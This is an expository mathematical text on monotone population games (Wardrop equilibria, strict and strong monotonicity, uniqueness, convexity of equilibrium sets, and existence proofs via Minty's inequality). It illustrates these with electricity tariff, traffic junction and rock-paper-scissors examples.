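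Hofbauer and Sandholm consider a large population whose members meet in random pairs and play rock-paper-scissors once, gaining w for a win and losing l for a defeat. Let X list the shares of the population that play rock, paper and scissors. The expected cost of playing rock is then lX_P − wX_S, where X_P and X_S are the shares for paper and scissors, and the other two costs follow the same pattern. If c(X) lists these three costs and a player's action x lists the probabilities of the three moves, the player's expected cost is ⟨x, c(X)⟩, with no private utility.

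The shares always add up to 1, so the entries of any change d in them add up to 0. For such changes,

⟨c(X) − c(Y), d⟩ = ½(w − l) · |d|²,

where |d|² is the sum of the squares of the entries. The game is therefore monotone exactly when a win gains at least as much as a defeat costs. With w = 2 and l = 1, it is monotone even though the symmetric part of J has the eigenvalue −1. That eigenvalue belongs to the direction (1, 1, 1), in which all three shares would have to rise together.

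### When private utilities make up for the cost mapping

A game can be monotone even if c is not monotone for changes that the population can make. Suppose that c falls short by at most ℓ, meaning that

⟨c(X) − c(Y), X − Y⟩ ≥ −ℓ |X − Y|² for all X and Y.

At the junction, ℓ is 0.5, the size of the negative eigenvalue. Suppose also that every private utility is strongly concave with modulus α, which means that its gradient falls at a rate of at least α in every direction:

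⟨∇u_θ(x_θ) − ∇u_θ(y_θ), x_θ − y_θ⟩ ≤ −α |x_θ − y_θ|².

The two parts of the earlier proof now add up to at least

α ∫ |x_θ − y_θ|² dθ − ℓ |X − Y|².

The last term contains the square of the average change, while the integral is the average of the squared changes. By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the whole expression is at least

(α − ℓ) ∫ |x_θ − y_θ|² dθ.

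The game is monotone if α = ℓ, and strongly monotone with modulus α − ℓ if α > ℓ. If c is monotone, then ℓ = 0, so concave utilities are enough to make the game monotone. The game can also be monotone when c is not.

Jensen's inequality holds with equality when all players change their actions in the same way. If their changes partly cancel, the aggregate moves less and the shortcoming of c matters less. If X were the sum of the actions of N players who take it as given, rather than their average, the same argument would require α to exceed Nℓ, because N players moving together change a sum N times as much as they change an average.

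The junction shows what happens on either side of the threshold. Suppose the players are hauliers who dislike depending on one road, with private utility −α(x₁² + x₂²)/2. Given the average X₁, a haulier's best flow on road 1 is

x₁ = 5 + (X₁ − 5)/(2α),

or the nearest possible flow if this is below 0 or above 10. All hauliers make the same choice, so in equilibrium x₁ = X₁. With α = 0.25, the three equilibria are still there, at 0, 5 and 10. At the threshold α = 0.5, the formula reduces to x₁ = X₁, and every division of the flow is an equilibrium as long as all hauliers choose it. With α = 1, only the even division remains.

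If there are no private utilities, the integral in the definition of a monotone game equals ⟨c(X) − c(Y), X − Y⟩, so the game is monotone if and only if c is monotone on the aggregates that the population can reach.

The trade-off works in one direction only. A strongly monotone c cannot make up for private utilities that are not concave. Suppose all players have the same action set and the same u. Let half of them play a and the other half b, and compare this with the profile in which the two halves have exchanged actions. The aggregate is the same in both profiles, so the part with c is zero no matter how steeply the costs rise. What remains is

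−⟨∇u(a) − ∇u(b), a − b⟩.

If the game is monotone, this must be nonnegative for every a and b, which is equivalent to u being concave. Mertikopoulos and Zhou obtain a similar result for finitely many players. They change one player's action while holding the others fixed, and show that each player's payoff in a monotone game is concave in that player's own action. In a continuum, changing one player's action does not change the integral, so the argument exchanges the actions of two groups instead.

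### Convex potentials

In some monotone games, finding an equilibrium amounts to minimizing a single function. Suppose c is the gradient of a function P of the aggregate, and define the potential

Φ(x) = P(X) − ∫ u_θ(x_θ) dθ.

If the population starts at x* and moves towards another profile x, the initial rate of change of Φ is

⟨c(X*), X − X*⟩ − ∫ ⟨∇u_θ(x*_θ), x_θ − x*_θ⟩ dθ,

which is exactly the left side of the variational inequality. An equilibrium is therefore a profile from which no move initially lowers Φ. If c is monotone, P is convex, and so is Φ when the utilities are concave. The Wardrop equilibria are then exactly the profiles that minimize Φ.

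Beckmann and colleagues used this idea in their 1956 model of road networks. When each cost depends only on its own total, P always exists and is the sum of the areas under the cost curves, each from zero up to the current total. In the electricity example,

P(X) = X_O²/2 + 3X_P²/2.

With X_O + X_P = 10, this is smallest at 7.5 kWh off-peak and 2.5 kWh at peak, the equilibrium found earlier.

The potential generally differs from what the players pay. It is calculated using the unit cost that applied when each unit was added, whereas the players pay the final unit cost on every unit. In the electricity example, the average bill happens to be twice P, so the equilibrium also gives the lowest average bill. If peak electricity cost an extra 4 per kWh, average peak use would be 1.5 kWh in equilibrium, but the average bill would be lowest at 2 kWh.

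If roads affect one another, c is a gradient only if J is symmetric, meaning that traffic on road i changes the cost of road j at the same rate as traffic on road j changes the cost of road i. Monotonicity does not require symmetry. The mapping c(X) = (X₂, −X₁) from earlier is monotone, but its matrix J = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] is not symmetric, so c is not the gradient of any function. This J rotates every vector by 90 degrees.

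Gemp and Mahadevan (2017), in *Online Monotone Games*, use a circular field of this kind to distinguish monotone mappings from gradients of convex functions. If c were the gradient of a function P, integrating ⟨c(X), dX⟩ along a path would give the change in P, which is zero along any path that returns to its starting point. Around the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), in that order, the bottom and left sides contribute 0 and the right and top sides contribute −1 each. The total is −2, so no such P exists.

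Rock-paper-scissors with w = l behaves the same way. Hofbauer and Sandholm call games in which the monotone inequality always holds with equality "null stable". They show that zero-sum games between two populations are null stable, because one population's gain is the other's loss and the two effects cancel.

A mapping can also be a gradient without being monotone. For example, (X₂, X₁) is the gradient of X₁X₂, which is not convex. All four combinations are possible:

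| c(X) | Monotone | Gradient of a function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (X₁, 3X₂), as in the electricity example | yes | yes |
| (X₂, −X₁), the quarter turn | yes | no |
| (X₂, X₁), where each road slows only the other | no | yes |
| (X₁ + 3X₂, X₂), the junction | no | no |

Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in nonatomic games, Part I*, state in terms of payoffs that a game with a potential is monotone exactly when the potential is concave. They consider congestion games with a continuum of players the most important example.

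A potential requires exact symmetry, so even a small asymmetry rules it out. If c(X) = (X₁, X₂) and we add a slight effect of road 2 on road 1, so that c₁ = X₁ + 0.1X₂, the function P no longer exists. But c is still monotone, because the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of its Jacobian are 1.05 and 0.95, both well above zero. According to Hofbauer and Sandholm, Smith (1979) and Dafermos (1980) made this point about traffic models, in which drivers on different routes often affect each other unequally.

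Monotone games without a potential lack a convergence guarantee that potential games have. Hofbauer and Sandholm consider adjustment processes in which people tend to move towards options with higher current payoffs. Any process that satisfies a mild version of this condition reaches equilibrium in every potential game, because each step improves the potential. But they construct such a process that fails to reach equilibrium in some monotone games.

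### Other names, and other games called monotone

The condition has several names because researchers in different fields arrived at it separately. Rosen's version, "diagonal strict concavity", applies to finitely many players, allows weights, and requires strict inequality between different profiles. Hofbauer and Sandholm call population games that satisfy the unweighted condition "stable", and Sandholm (2015) calls them "contractive". Sorin and Wan (2015), in *Finite composite games*, use "dissipative" for games between populations, between players who can divide their flow, and between players who cannot. Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning in time-varying games*, chose "monotone" to make the connection with variational inequalities clear. Most of these papers work with payoffs instead of costs, which reverses the inequality, so a game is monotone when the expression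 is at most zero.

The name "stable" can mislead, because the condition concerns payoffs, not how play adjusts over time. The term has roots in biology, where a population is in an evolutionarily stable state if a small group playing differently would do worse than everyone else. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that a game in which members of one population meet in random pairs is strictly stable if it has such a state with every strategy in use.

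Supermodular games are a different class, in which a higher action by others makes a higher action more attractive to each player. With one good and costs xc(X) − u(x), this happens when c falls as X rises, the opposite of what a monotone c requires. For example, suppose each player in a messaging network sends between 0 and 10 messages, each message brings a benefit of 2X, and the effort of writing gives a private utility of −x − x²/2. A player does best to send nothing if nobody else writes and to send 10 if everyone else sends 10, so both are equilibria, as is everyone sending exactly one. Here α = 1 is less than ℓ = 2, so the concavity of the utilities does not offset the falling cost.

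If the benefit per message is only X/2, then ℓ is 0.5 and the game is both supermodular and monotone. It has just one equilibrium, in which nobody writes. The two conditions therefore overlap, but they support different arguments for existence. In a supermodular game, an equilibrium exists because each player's best response rises with the others' actions, and the payoffs do not have to be concave.

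*An extension of the existence theorem of a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium* (Sato and Kawasaki, 2009) uses "monotone game" for something closer to a supermodular game. Each player has a finite, ordered list of actions, such as low, medium and high. The game is monotone in this sense if, whenever the others move up in the order, each player has a best response at least as high as any they had before. The order of a player's actions may be reversed. Such a game always has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. The definition involves no gradients or convex action sets, and results about one kind of monotone game do not carry over to the other.

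## Strict and strong monotonicity, and when the equilibrium is unique

Every equilibrium of the electricity example has the same averages, 7.5 kWh off-peak and 2.5 kWh at peak, but many different household schedules produce them. In other monotone games, even the averages can differ between equilibria. If electricity costs 5 per kWh in both periods no matter how much people use, c is constant and therefore monotone, and every profile is an equilibrium. Ruling out one or both kinds of multiplicity requires a stronger condition than monotonicity.

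### Four stronger conditions

Let x and y be two profiles with aggregates X and Y, and write

D(x, y) = ∫ ⟨g_x(θ) − g_y(θ), x_θ − y_θ⟩ dθ

for the integral that is never negative in a monotone game. Jacquot and Wan define four stronger versions of monotonicity. Two of them compare profiles, and the other two compare only aggregates:

| A monotone game is | if, for all profiles x and y, |
| --- | --- |
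| strictly monotone | D(x, y) = 0 only when x = y |
| aggregatively strictly monotone | D(x, y) = 0 only when X = Y |
| strongly monotone with modulus α > 0 | D(x, y) ≥ α ∫ \|x_θ − y_θ\|² dθ |
| aggregatively strongly monotone with modulus β > 0 | D(x, y) ≥ β \|X − Y\|² |

Here x = y means that the two profiles agree for almost every player.

A strict condition requires D to be positive whenever the change is nonzero. A strong condition requires D to be at least a positive constant times the square of the change. Duvocelle and colleagues note that strictly and strongly convex functions differ in the same way. For example, x² is both strictly and strongly convex, but x⁴ is only strictly convex because it is too flat near zero.

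A strong condition implies the strict condition of the same kind, because D = 0 forces the squared distance to be zero. A condition on profiles also implies the matching condition on aggregates. For the strict versions this is immediate, since equal profiles have equal aggregates. For the strong versions it follows from Jensen's inequality, which gives |X − Y|² ≤ ∫ |x_θ − y_θ|² dθ, so a strongly monotone game is aggregatively strongly monotone with at least the same modulus. (If X were the sum of N players' actions, the modulus would be α/N.)

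None of these implications can be reversed, and strict monotonicity and aggregative strong monotonicity do not imply each other. The electricity example is aggregatively strongly monotone but not strictly monotone. A game in which each player chooses a number x between 0 and 1, with no shared cost and with private utility −x⁴, is strictly monotone but not aggregatively strongly monotone. If everyone moves from 0 to t, D is 4t³ · t = 4t⁴, while the squared change in the aggregate is t². No positive β satisfies 4t⁴ ≥ βt² for every small t.

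Jacquot and Wan define aggregatively strict monotonicity with "if and only if" where the table has "only when". Taken literally, their definition requires D to be zero whenever two profiles have the same aggregate. But suppose every player has private utility −x²/2, half of them choose 0 and the other half choose 1, and then the two halves swap actions. The aggregate stays at 1/2, but D is 1. This game would fail the literal definition however steep its shared cost was, which contradicts the result that Jacquot and Wan state next. The "only when" version avoids this problem and is sufficient for their uniqueness proof.

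### Curvature in u and curvature in c

For costs of the form ⟨x_θ, c(X)⟩ − u_θ(x_θ), the proof that the game is monotone split D into two parts:

D(x, y) = ⟨c(X) − c(Y), X − Y⟩ − ∫ ⟨∇u_θ(x_θ) − ∇u_θ(y_θ), x_θ − y_θ⟩ dθ.

We call the product with c the shared part, and the integral with its minus sign the private part. Both parts are nonnegative when c is monotone and the utilities are concave. Under these assumptions, Jacquot and Wan list four ways to get a stronger condition, one for each row of the table, but omit the proofs, which are short.

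*Strictly concave utilities make the game strictly monotone.* The graph of a strictly concave function touches each tangent plane at only one point, so the two tangent-plane inequalities in the earlier proof are strict whenever x_θ ≠ y_θ. Player θ's term in the private part is then positive. The private part is the integral of these terms, which are never negative, so it is positive if x and y differ for a group of players of positive length. The shared part cannot cancel it, so D > 0.

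*A strictly monotone c makes the game aggregatively strictly monotone.* If D = 0, both parts must be zero, and because c is strictly monotone, the shared part is zero only when X = Y.

*Strongly concave utilities make the game strongly monotone.* If u_θ is strongly concave with modulus α_θ, player θ's term in the private part is at least α_θ |x_θ − y_θ|². Let α be the infimum of the α_θ. If α is positive, then D is at least α ∫ |x_θ − y_θ|² dθ.

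If c is strongly monotone, the game is aggregatively strongly monotone, because the shared part is at least β |X − Y|² and the private part is nonnegative.

Strong concavity must hold with one positive modulus for all players, not just a positive modulus for each. Suppose there is one good, c(X) = X, and player θ has the utility −θx²/2. The utilities of players near θ = 0 have almost no curvature. If every player with θ below a small number ε uses one unit more, the aggregate rises by ε, the shared part of D is ε² and the private part is ε²/2. The squared distance between the profiles is ε, so D is 1.5ε times the squared distance. Since this ratio goes to zero with ε, the game is not strongly monotone, although it is strictly monotone.

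When both kinds of curvature are present, they add up:

D(x, y) ≥ α ∫ |x_θ − y_θ|² dθ + β |X − Y|².

By Jensen's inequality, the game is then aggregatively strongly monotone with modulus α + β, so curvature in u also helps to determine the aggregate. Curvature in c does not help to determine the profile, because if two equally large groups exchange actions, the aggregate stays the same and the shared part is zero, however steep the shared cost is.

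### Strictly increasing costs

Suppose each unit cost c_t depends only on its own total X_t. In their 2018 and 2019 preprints, Jacquot and Wan mistakenly write that c is strongly monotone if every c_t is strictly increasing. Strictly increasing costs make c strictly monotone, but not necessarily strongly monotone.

With a single good, c(X) = X³ is strictly but not strongly monotone. For Y = 0, the product (c(X) − c(Y))(X − Y) is X⁴, which is smaller than βX² whenever 0 < X < √β, however small β > 0 is. The slope of X³ is zero at X = 0, so a small change there hardly affects the cost.

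For differentiable costs that each depend only on their own total, c is strongly monotone with modulus β exactly when every slope is at least β over the whole range of totals. *Efficient Estimation of Equilibria of Large Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Players* (2018) correctly requires each c_t to be "β_t-strictly increasing" and takes β to be the smallest of the β_t.

The distinction matters for traffic. The slope of Wardrop's formula for journey time, b/(1 − q/p), is never below b/p, so the cost is strongly monotone. A widely used later formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads makes the delay proportional to the fourth power of the flow. Its slope is zero on an empty road, so the cost is strictly but not strongly monotone if some roads may be nearly empty.

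In the electricity example, the unit costs X_O and 3X_P have slopes 1 and 3, so β = 1, the smaller slope, which Jacquot and Wan also use. A larger modulus is possible because the averages must add up to 10 kWh. If off-peak use rises by d, peak use falls by d, so the shared part is d² + 3d² = 4d², while |X − Y|² is 2d². The modulus is therefore 2, the average of the two slopes, for the aggregates that the population can reach.

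The slip does not affect uniqueness, which requires only the strict conditions, but it does affect the error bounds for approximate equilibria, which have β in the denominator.

### At most one equilibrium

Suppose that x and y are both equilibria. If there is a shared limit on the aggregate, suppose that they are variational equilibria, so both respect the limit. The variational inequality at x holds against every allowed profile, including y, and the one at y holds against x:

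∫ ⟨g_x(θ), y_θ − x_θ⟩ dθ ≥ 0 and ∫ ⟨g_y(θ), x_θ − y_θ⟩ dθ ≥ 0.

The sum of the two left sides is −D(x, y), so D(x, y) ≤ 0. In a monotone game D(x, y) ≥ 0 as well, so D(x, y) = 0 for any two equilibria x and y. The rest of Jacquot and Wan's uniqueness theorem follows from the definitions. If the game is strictly monotone, then x = y, so there is at most one equilibrium. If it is aggregatively strictly monotone, then X = Y, so all equilibria have the same aggregate.

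The earlier *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* (2018) has both results for a routing game: the equilibrium profile is unique if utilities are strictly concave, and the aggregate is unique if c is strictly monotone. Paccagnan and colleagues have similar results for finitely many price-taking players with shared limits. The average action is unique if the price is strongly monotone, even without private costs, and the variational equilibrium is unique if the stacked gradient is strongly monotone.

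The two-firm market shows both kinds of curvature at work. The price is 12 − X, where X is now the sum of the two outputs, and production costs are x²/2. If the firms take the price as given and their outputs change by d₁ and d₂, then

D = (d₁² + d₂²) + (d₁ + d₂)².

The production costs contribute the squares of the individual changes, and the price contributes the square of the total change. The game is strongly monotone with modulus 1, so (4, 4) is its only Wardrop equilibrium.

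Now suppose that each unit costs 4 to produce, however many a firm makes. The production cost is then linear, so only (d₁ + d₂)² is left. In equilibrium the price must be 4, so total output is 8. Any division of the 8 units between the firms is an equilibrium, because neither makes a profit or a loss on any unit. Economists know this from competitive markets with constant unit costs, where theory determines the size of the industry but not of each firm.

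If the firms instead take into account their own effect on the price, D increases by another d₁² + d₂² in either version of the market. With the original production costs, the modulus rises to 2, and (3, 3) is the only Nash equilibrium. With the constant unit cost, the division of output is no longer arbitrary, and each firm produces 8/3 units. D gains this term because the price is linear in total output. With other price or cost functions, the players' own effects can make D negative.

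In the third case of Jacquot and Wan's theorem, there is at most one equilibrium if the game is aggregatively strictly monotone, every player's cost is strictly convex in the player's own action, and there is no shared limit. They argue that any two equilibria have the same aggregate, and that only one action minimizes each player's cost given that aggregate. This argument fails with a shared limit because an action in a variational equilibrium need not minimize the player's cost, as in the example of the cap on peak electricity.

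If D(x, y) = 0, then X = Y, so both gradients in each player's term are taken at the same aggregate. Strict convexity makes player θ's term positive whenever x_θ ≠ y_θ, so D can be zero only if x = y. The game is therefore strictly monotone and has at most one variational equilibrium, with or without a shared limit. For costs of the form ⟨x, c(X)⟩ − u(x), strict convexity means strictly concave utilities, which already make the game strictly monotone when c is only monotone.

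Strict monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness. In two-player rock-paper-scissors, D is zero for every pair of profiles, as in the zero-sum games mentioned earlier, but the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Sakos makes the game strongly monotone by subtracting μ/2 times the sum of the squared probabilities from each player's payoff, which raises D to μ times the squared distance between the two profiles.

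### Which households use electricity at peak

In the electricity example, c is strongly monotone, so every equilibrium has the same averages. But there are no private utilities, so D is zero for any two profiles with the same averages, and any profile with an average of 2.5 kWh at peak is an equilibrium.

These profiles can be very different. In one equilibrium, households with less than 10 kWh use everything at peak, and the others use everything off-peak. In another, households with more than about 17.3 kWh, the largest 13 per cent, use everything at peak, and the others use everything off-peak. About 63 per cent of households have opposite schedules in the two profiles. An operator could use the model to forecast the load on the national grid but not the load in a street of large houses.

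The households' bills are the same in every equilibrium because each kWh costs 7.5 in both periods. In general, if there is no shared limit and all equilibria have the same aggregate, each player faces the same unit costs in every equilibrium and therefore has the same lowest possible cost.

This is no longer true with a shared limit. Under the cap of 2 kWh at peak, the unit costs are 8 off-peak and 6 at peak. A household with 20 kWh therefore pays 160 if it uses everything off-peak and 120 if it uses everything at peak, and each case occurs in some variational equilibrium. The model determines the total bill but not which households get the cheaper peak electricity. The extra charge of 2 per kWh at peak would make the two bills equal.

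### Adding a private preference

Suppose now that households dislike concentrating their use in one period, with private utility

u(x_O, x_P) = −(α/2)(x_O² + x_P²).

This is strongly concave with modulus α, so the game is strongly monotone and has at most one equilibrium. To find it, let Δ be the peak unit cost minus the off-peak one. A household with E kWh balances its marginal costs in the two periods by using

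x_P = E/2 − Δ/(2α)

at peak, or nothing if this number is negative.

With α = 0.25, the equilibrium has Δ = 1.25. Households with less than 5 kWh use everything off-peak, and every other household uses E/2 − 2.5 kWh at peak. Average peak use is 2.8125 kWh, so the unit costs are 7.1875 off-peak and 8.4375 at peak, which differ by 1.25, as required. A household with 20 kWh uses 12.5 kWh off-peak and 7.5 kWh at peak, and its marginal cost is the same in both periods, since 7.1875 + 0.25 · 12.5 = 8.4375 + 0.25 · 7.5 = 10.3125. No household is indifferent any more, and exchanging the schedules of two groups of different households would raise at least one household's cost.

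Any positive α makes the equilibrium unique, even 0.001, but when α is that small, the forecast for a single household is very sensitive to the unit costs. If the gap between the unit costs changes by 0.1, the formula shifts a household's peak use by 0.2 kWh when α is 0.25, but by 50 kWh when α is 0.001, which is more than any household has. A small error in the forecast prices would therefore move a household from its lowest possible peak use to its highest, or the reverse.

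As α goes to zero, the averages return to 7.5 and 2.5 kWh, and the profile approaches the equilibrium of the original game that minimizes the average of x_O² + x_P². In this equilibrium, households with less than about 5.9 kWh use everything off-peak, and the rest use E/2 − 2.93 kWh at peak. If the households instead had a slight preference for their usual schedule h_θ, with utility −(α/2)|x_θ − h_θ|², the profile would approach the equilibrium closest to those schedules. So an analyst who adds even a very weak preference, only to make the equilibrium unique, also selects which equilibrium the model gives.

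### The equilibria of a monotone game form a convex set

When a monotone game has several equilibria, any mixture of two of them is also an equilibrium. A mixture here is a weighted average, in which player θ's action is λx_θ + (1 − λ)y_θ for some λ between 0 and 1. This is hard to see from the variational inequality itself, because the gradient is evaluated at the equilibrium and changes from one equilibrium to the next. The proof uses a second inequality, named after the mathematician Minty, that evaluates the gradient at the other profile. In a monotone game, x* is an equilibrium exactly when

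∫ ⟨g_x(θ), x_θ − x*_θ⟩ dθ ≥ 0 for every allowed profile x.

If x* is an equilibrium, the integral with the gradient at x* is nonnegative. Monotonicity gives D(x, x*) ≥ 0, so replacing the gradient at x* by the gradient at x cannot decrease the integral, and the inequality follows.

For the converse, suppose that x* satisfies Minty's inequality, and take any allowed profile x. The profile z = x* + t(x − x*), with t between 0 and 1, is also allowed, because the set of profiles is convex. Applying Minty's inequality to z and dividing by t gives

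∫ ⟨g_z(θ), x_θ − x*_θ⟩ dθ ≥ 0.

As t goes to zero, z approaches x*. If the gradients are continuous, the inequality then holds with g_x* in place of g_z, which is the original variational inequality.

In Minty's inequality, x* appears only in the difference x_θ − x*_θ, so for a fixed x the left side is a linear function of x* plus a constant. If two profiles satisfy the inequality for every x, so does every mixture of them, and the mixtures are therefore equilibria. The argument also covers variational equilibria under a shared limit, since a convex limit allows mixtures of allowed profiles. For finitely many players, Duvocelle and colleagues add that the set of equilibria is compact.

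In the electricity example, under an equal mixture of the two extreme equilibria, households below 10 kWh and those above 17.3 kWh split their energy evenly between peak and off-peak use, while those in between use all of theirs off-peak. Average peak use is again 2.5 kWh.

The equation D(x, y) = 0 also restricts how two equilibria can differ. If the costs are ⟨x, c(X)⟩ − u(x), c is monotone and the utilities are concave, then D is the sum of a shared part and a private part, neither of which is negative, so both must be zero.

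Suppose first that each c_t depends only on its own total and is nondecreasing. The shared part is a sum of products (c_t(X_t) − c_t(Y_t))(X_t − Y_t), none of which is negative, so each is zero. For each t, either the unit costs are equal or the totals X_t and Y_t are, and equal totals give equal unit costs. All equilibria therefore have the same unit costs, even if their totals differ. For example, suppose a tariff stays at 7.5 while average use is between 7 and 8 kWh off-peak and between 2 and 3 kWh at peak, and rises with use outside these ranges. Any averages within the ranges that add up to 10 kWh are in equilibrium, and the price is 7.5 in every case.

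The private part is zero only if, for almost every player, the slope of u_θ along the line from x_θ to y_θ is the same at both ends. Since u_θ is concave, it must then be linear between the two actions. A player with a strictly concave utility therefore takes the same action in every equilibrium, whatever the other players' utilities are. If only half the households in the electricity example had the quadratic preference, their schedules would be the same in every equilibrium, and only the other half could choose between equally good schedules.

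## Proving that an equilibrium exists

The uniqueness results show that there is at most one equilibrium, but not that one exists. Existence proofs usually look for a fixed point, a point that a suitably chosen mapping sends to itself. With finitely many players, such a proof doesn't require monotonicity. The usual proof fails with a continuum of players, and Jacquot and Wan use monotonicity to get around this. For the games in their model, however, another argument proves existence without monotonicity.

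### Finitely many dimensions

Suppose that finitely many numbers describe a profile, that the set K of allowed profiles is closed, bounded and convex, and that F is continuous on K. Let P(z) be the projection of z onto K, which is the point of K nearest to z. The mapping

x ↦ P(x − F(x))

moves every player a step in the direction that lowers the player's own cost, and then goes to the nearest allowed profile.

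A fixed point x* of this mapping solves the variational inequality. The point P(z) of K nearest to z satisfies ⟨z − P(z), x − P(z)⟩ ≤ 0 for every x in K, because otherwise a small move from P(z) towards x would come closer to z. Let z = x* − F(x*). Then P(z) = x* because x* is a fixed point, and the inequality becomes ⟨−F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≤ 0, which is equivalent to the variational inequality ⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0.

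A fixed point exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous mapping from a closed, bounded and convex set in finitely many dimensions to itself has at least one. In one dimension, the graph of a continuous function from [0, 1] to [0, 1] starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal. The theorem applies here because F is continuous and so is the projection, which never increases the distance between two points. Hartman and Stampacchia published this existence result in 1966.

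The result covers games that are not monotone, such as the junction with its three equilibria. But it does not show how to find an equilibrium, even in a monotone game. For example, the origin is the only solution for the quarter turn F(x) = (x₂, −x₁) on a disc around the origin. Repeating the step from any other point leads to the edge of the disc and then around it forever, 45 degrees at a time.

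Jacquot and Wan apply the result to a continuum with finitely many types of players, where all players of a type share an action set and a cost function. If all players of a type take the same action, I · T numbers describe a profile with I types and T goods, so the variational inequality has a solution among these symmetric profiles. It is still a solution when players of the same type may act differently. They all have the same gradient at a symmetric profile, so only the average of their new actions matters, and this average is an allowed action because the action set is convex. The paper's introduction lists monotonicity as a condition for this result, but the proof does not use it.

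### What goes wrong with a continuum

In the electricity example, every household has a different amount of energy, so there are infinitely many types and no finite list of numbers can describe a profile. Brouwer's theorem no longer applies, because a closed and bounded set of profiles need not be compact.

Suppose each player chooses a number between 0 and 1. In the first profile, players in the first half of the interval play 0 and those in the second half play 1. In the next profile, four equal intervals of players play 0, 1, 0, 1, then eight intervals alternate in the same way, and so on. Any two of these profiles differ by 1 for exactly half of the players, so the squared distance ∫ |x_θ − y_θ|² dθ between them is always 1/2, and no subsequence converges in this distance.

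A weaker notion of convergence restores compactness. A bounded sequence of profiles tends weakly to x if, for every fixed group of players, the group's total tends to its total under x. The alternating profiles tend weakly to the profile in which everyone plays 1/2, because about half of any fixed group plays 1 once the alternation is fine enough. By a standard theorem, a closed, bounded and convex set of profiles is weakly compact, so every sequence in it has a subsequence that tends weakly to a profile in the set.

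When profiles converge weakly, their gradients need not converge to the gradient at the limit. For example, if the private utility is −x⁴/4, the gradient of the cost contains the term x³. The alternating profiles take only the values 0 and 1, which equal their own cubes, so the cubes also tend weakly to 1/2. But the limit profile is 1/2, and its cube is 1/8. Brouwer's argument requires compactness and continuity in the same sense, whereas here the set is compact only in the weak sense and F is continuous only in the ordinary sense.

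In infinitely many dimensions the conclusion can fail as well as the proof. Take all infinite lists x = (x₁, x₂, …) whose squares add up to at most 1. They form the unit ball of a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space with its distances and angles. A well-known example that goes back to Kakutani is the mapping

T(x) = (√(1 − |x|²), x₁, x₂, …).

The map T shifts every entry of a list x one place to the right and fills the first place so that the new list has length exactly 1. T is continuous, but it has no fixed point. If T(x) = x, then x has length 1, so its first entry is zero. Each later entry equals the one before it, so every entry is zero, which contradicts x having length 1.

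Let F(x) = x − T(x). If x* solved the variational inequality on the ball, comparing it with the profile T(x*) would give −|x* − T(x*)|² ≥ 0. Then T(x*) would equal x*, which is impossible. So this variational inequality has no solution, although F is continuous and the ball is closed, bounded and convex.

The same mapping gives a game without an equilibrium. Player 1 chooses a list a from the ball at cost |a − b|², and player 2 chooses a list b at cost |b − T(a)|². Both costs are continuous, and each is convex in the player's own action. An equilibrium would require a = b and b = T(a), so a would be a fixed point of T, but T has no fixed point.

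F is not monotone. For example, if 0 is the zero list and y = (−½, −½, −½, −½, 0, 0, …), then ⟨F(y) − F(0), y − 0⟩ = −1/4. For monotone mappings, a solution does exist on such a ball.

### The proof for monotone games

Jacquot and Wan assume in their existence theorem that the action sets are closed and convex, lie in one common ball, and vary measurably from player to player. Bounding each set separately would not be enough, because if household θ had 1/θ kWh, the average would be infinite. The costs must be continuous, and they must be convex and differentiable in the player's own action, with one bound on the slopes for all players. If the game is also monotone on the profiles that respect the shared limit, a variational equilibrium exists. Jacquot and Wan derive this from a general theorem by Ding and Tarafdar (1996), but there is also a direct proof.

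Let F(x) denote the gradients of all players at the profile x, and let ⟨F(x), y⟩ denote the integral ∫ ⟨g_x(θ), y_θ⟩ dθ. The first step of the proof is to find a solution z of Minty's inequality, in which the gradient is taken at the other profile x. For each allowed x, let S(x) be the set of allowed profiles z with ⟨F(x), x − z⟩ ≥ 0. A solution of Minty's inequality is a profile that lies in all of these sets. If profiles in S(x) tend weakly to some z, then the corresponding products tend to ⟨F(x), x − z⟩, so z is also in S(x). The cubes cause no trouble here because they are those of the fixed profile x, not of the oscillating profiles. Each S(x) is therefore weakly closed.

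It is enough to show that any finitely many of them have a profile in common. Choose allowed profiles x¹, …, xⁿ. Their mixtures form a closed, bounded and convex set of finite dimension, so by Hartman and Stampacchia's result some mixture z satisfies ⟨F(z), xⁱ − z⟩ ≥ 0 for every i. Monotonicity then gives

⟨F(xⁱ), xⁱ − z⟩ ≥ ⟨F(z), xⁱ − z⟩ ≥ 0,

so z is in every S(xⁱ). In a compact set, if any finitely many closed sets from a family have a common point, then so does the whole family. Because the set of allowed profiles is weakly compact, some x* lies in every S(x).

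The step with finitely many profiles also has a proof that uses neither Brouwer's theorem nor continuity. Let a_ij = ⟨F(xⁱ), xⁱ − xʲ⟩, and consider a game in which Ann picks i, Bob picks j, and Ann pays Bob a_ij. Monotonicity means a_ij + a_ji ≥ 0. If Ann randomizes, Bob can use the same probabilities, and he then receives at least zero on average. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, Bob therefore has one set of probabilities that guarantees him at least zero on average whichever i Ann picks. The average of x¹, …, xⁿ weighted by these probabilities lies in every S(xⁱ).

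Finally, the proof derives the original inequality from Minty's by letting a profile on the line segment from x* to x approach x*, as in the proof that the equilibria of a monotone game form a convex set. Each player's gradient then tends to its value at x*, and the common bound on the slopes ensures that the integral does too. So the theorem requires continuity only along line segments.

As Arefizadeh and Nedić show in *Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2024), the return to the original inequality needs continuity but not monotonicity, while the converse, that every equilibrium satisfies Minty's inequality, needs monotonicity but not continuity. At the junction, the converse fails. With X₁ units on road 1, the left side of Minty's inequality for an equilibrium X₁* is

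(5 − X₁)(X₁ − X₁*).

This is negative for X₁* = 0 when X₁ is above 5, for X₁* = 10 when X₁ is below 5, and for X₁* = 5 at every other value of X₁. None of the three equilibria satisfies Minty's inequality, so this method cannot find any of them.

### Shared limits in the monotone proof

A shared constraint that requires the aggregate to lie in a closed convex set A hardly changes the proof. The aggregate depends linearly on the profile, so the profiles that satisfy the constraint form a closed convex set. Weak limits preserve the aggregate because it is the total for the group of all players.

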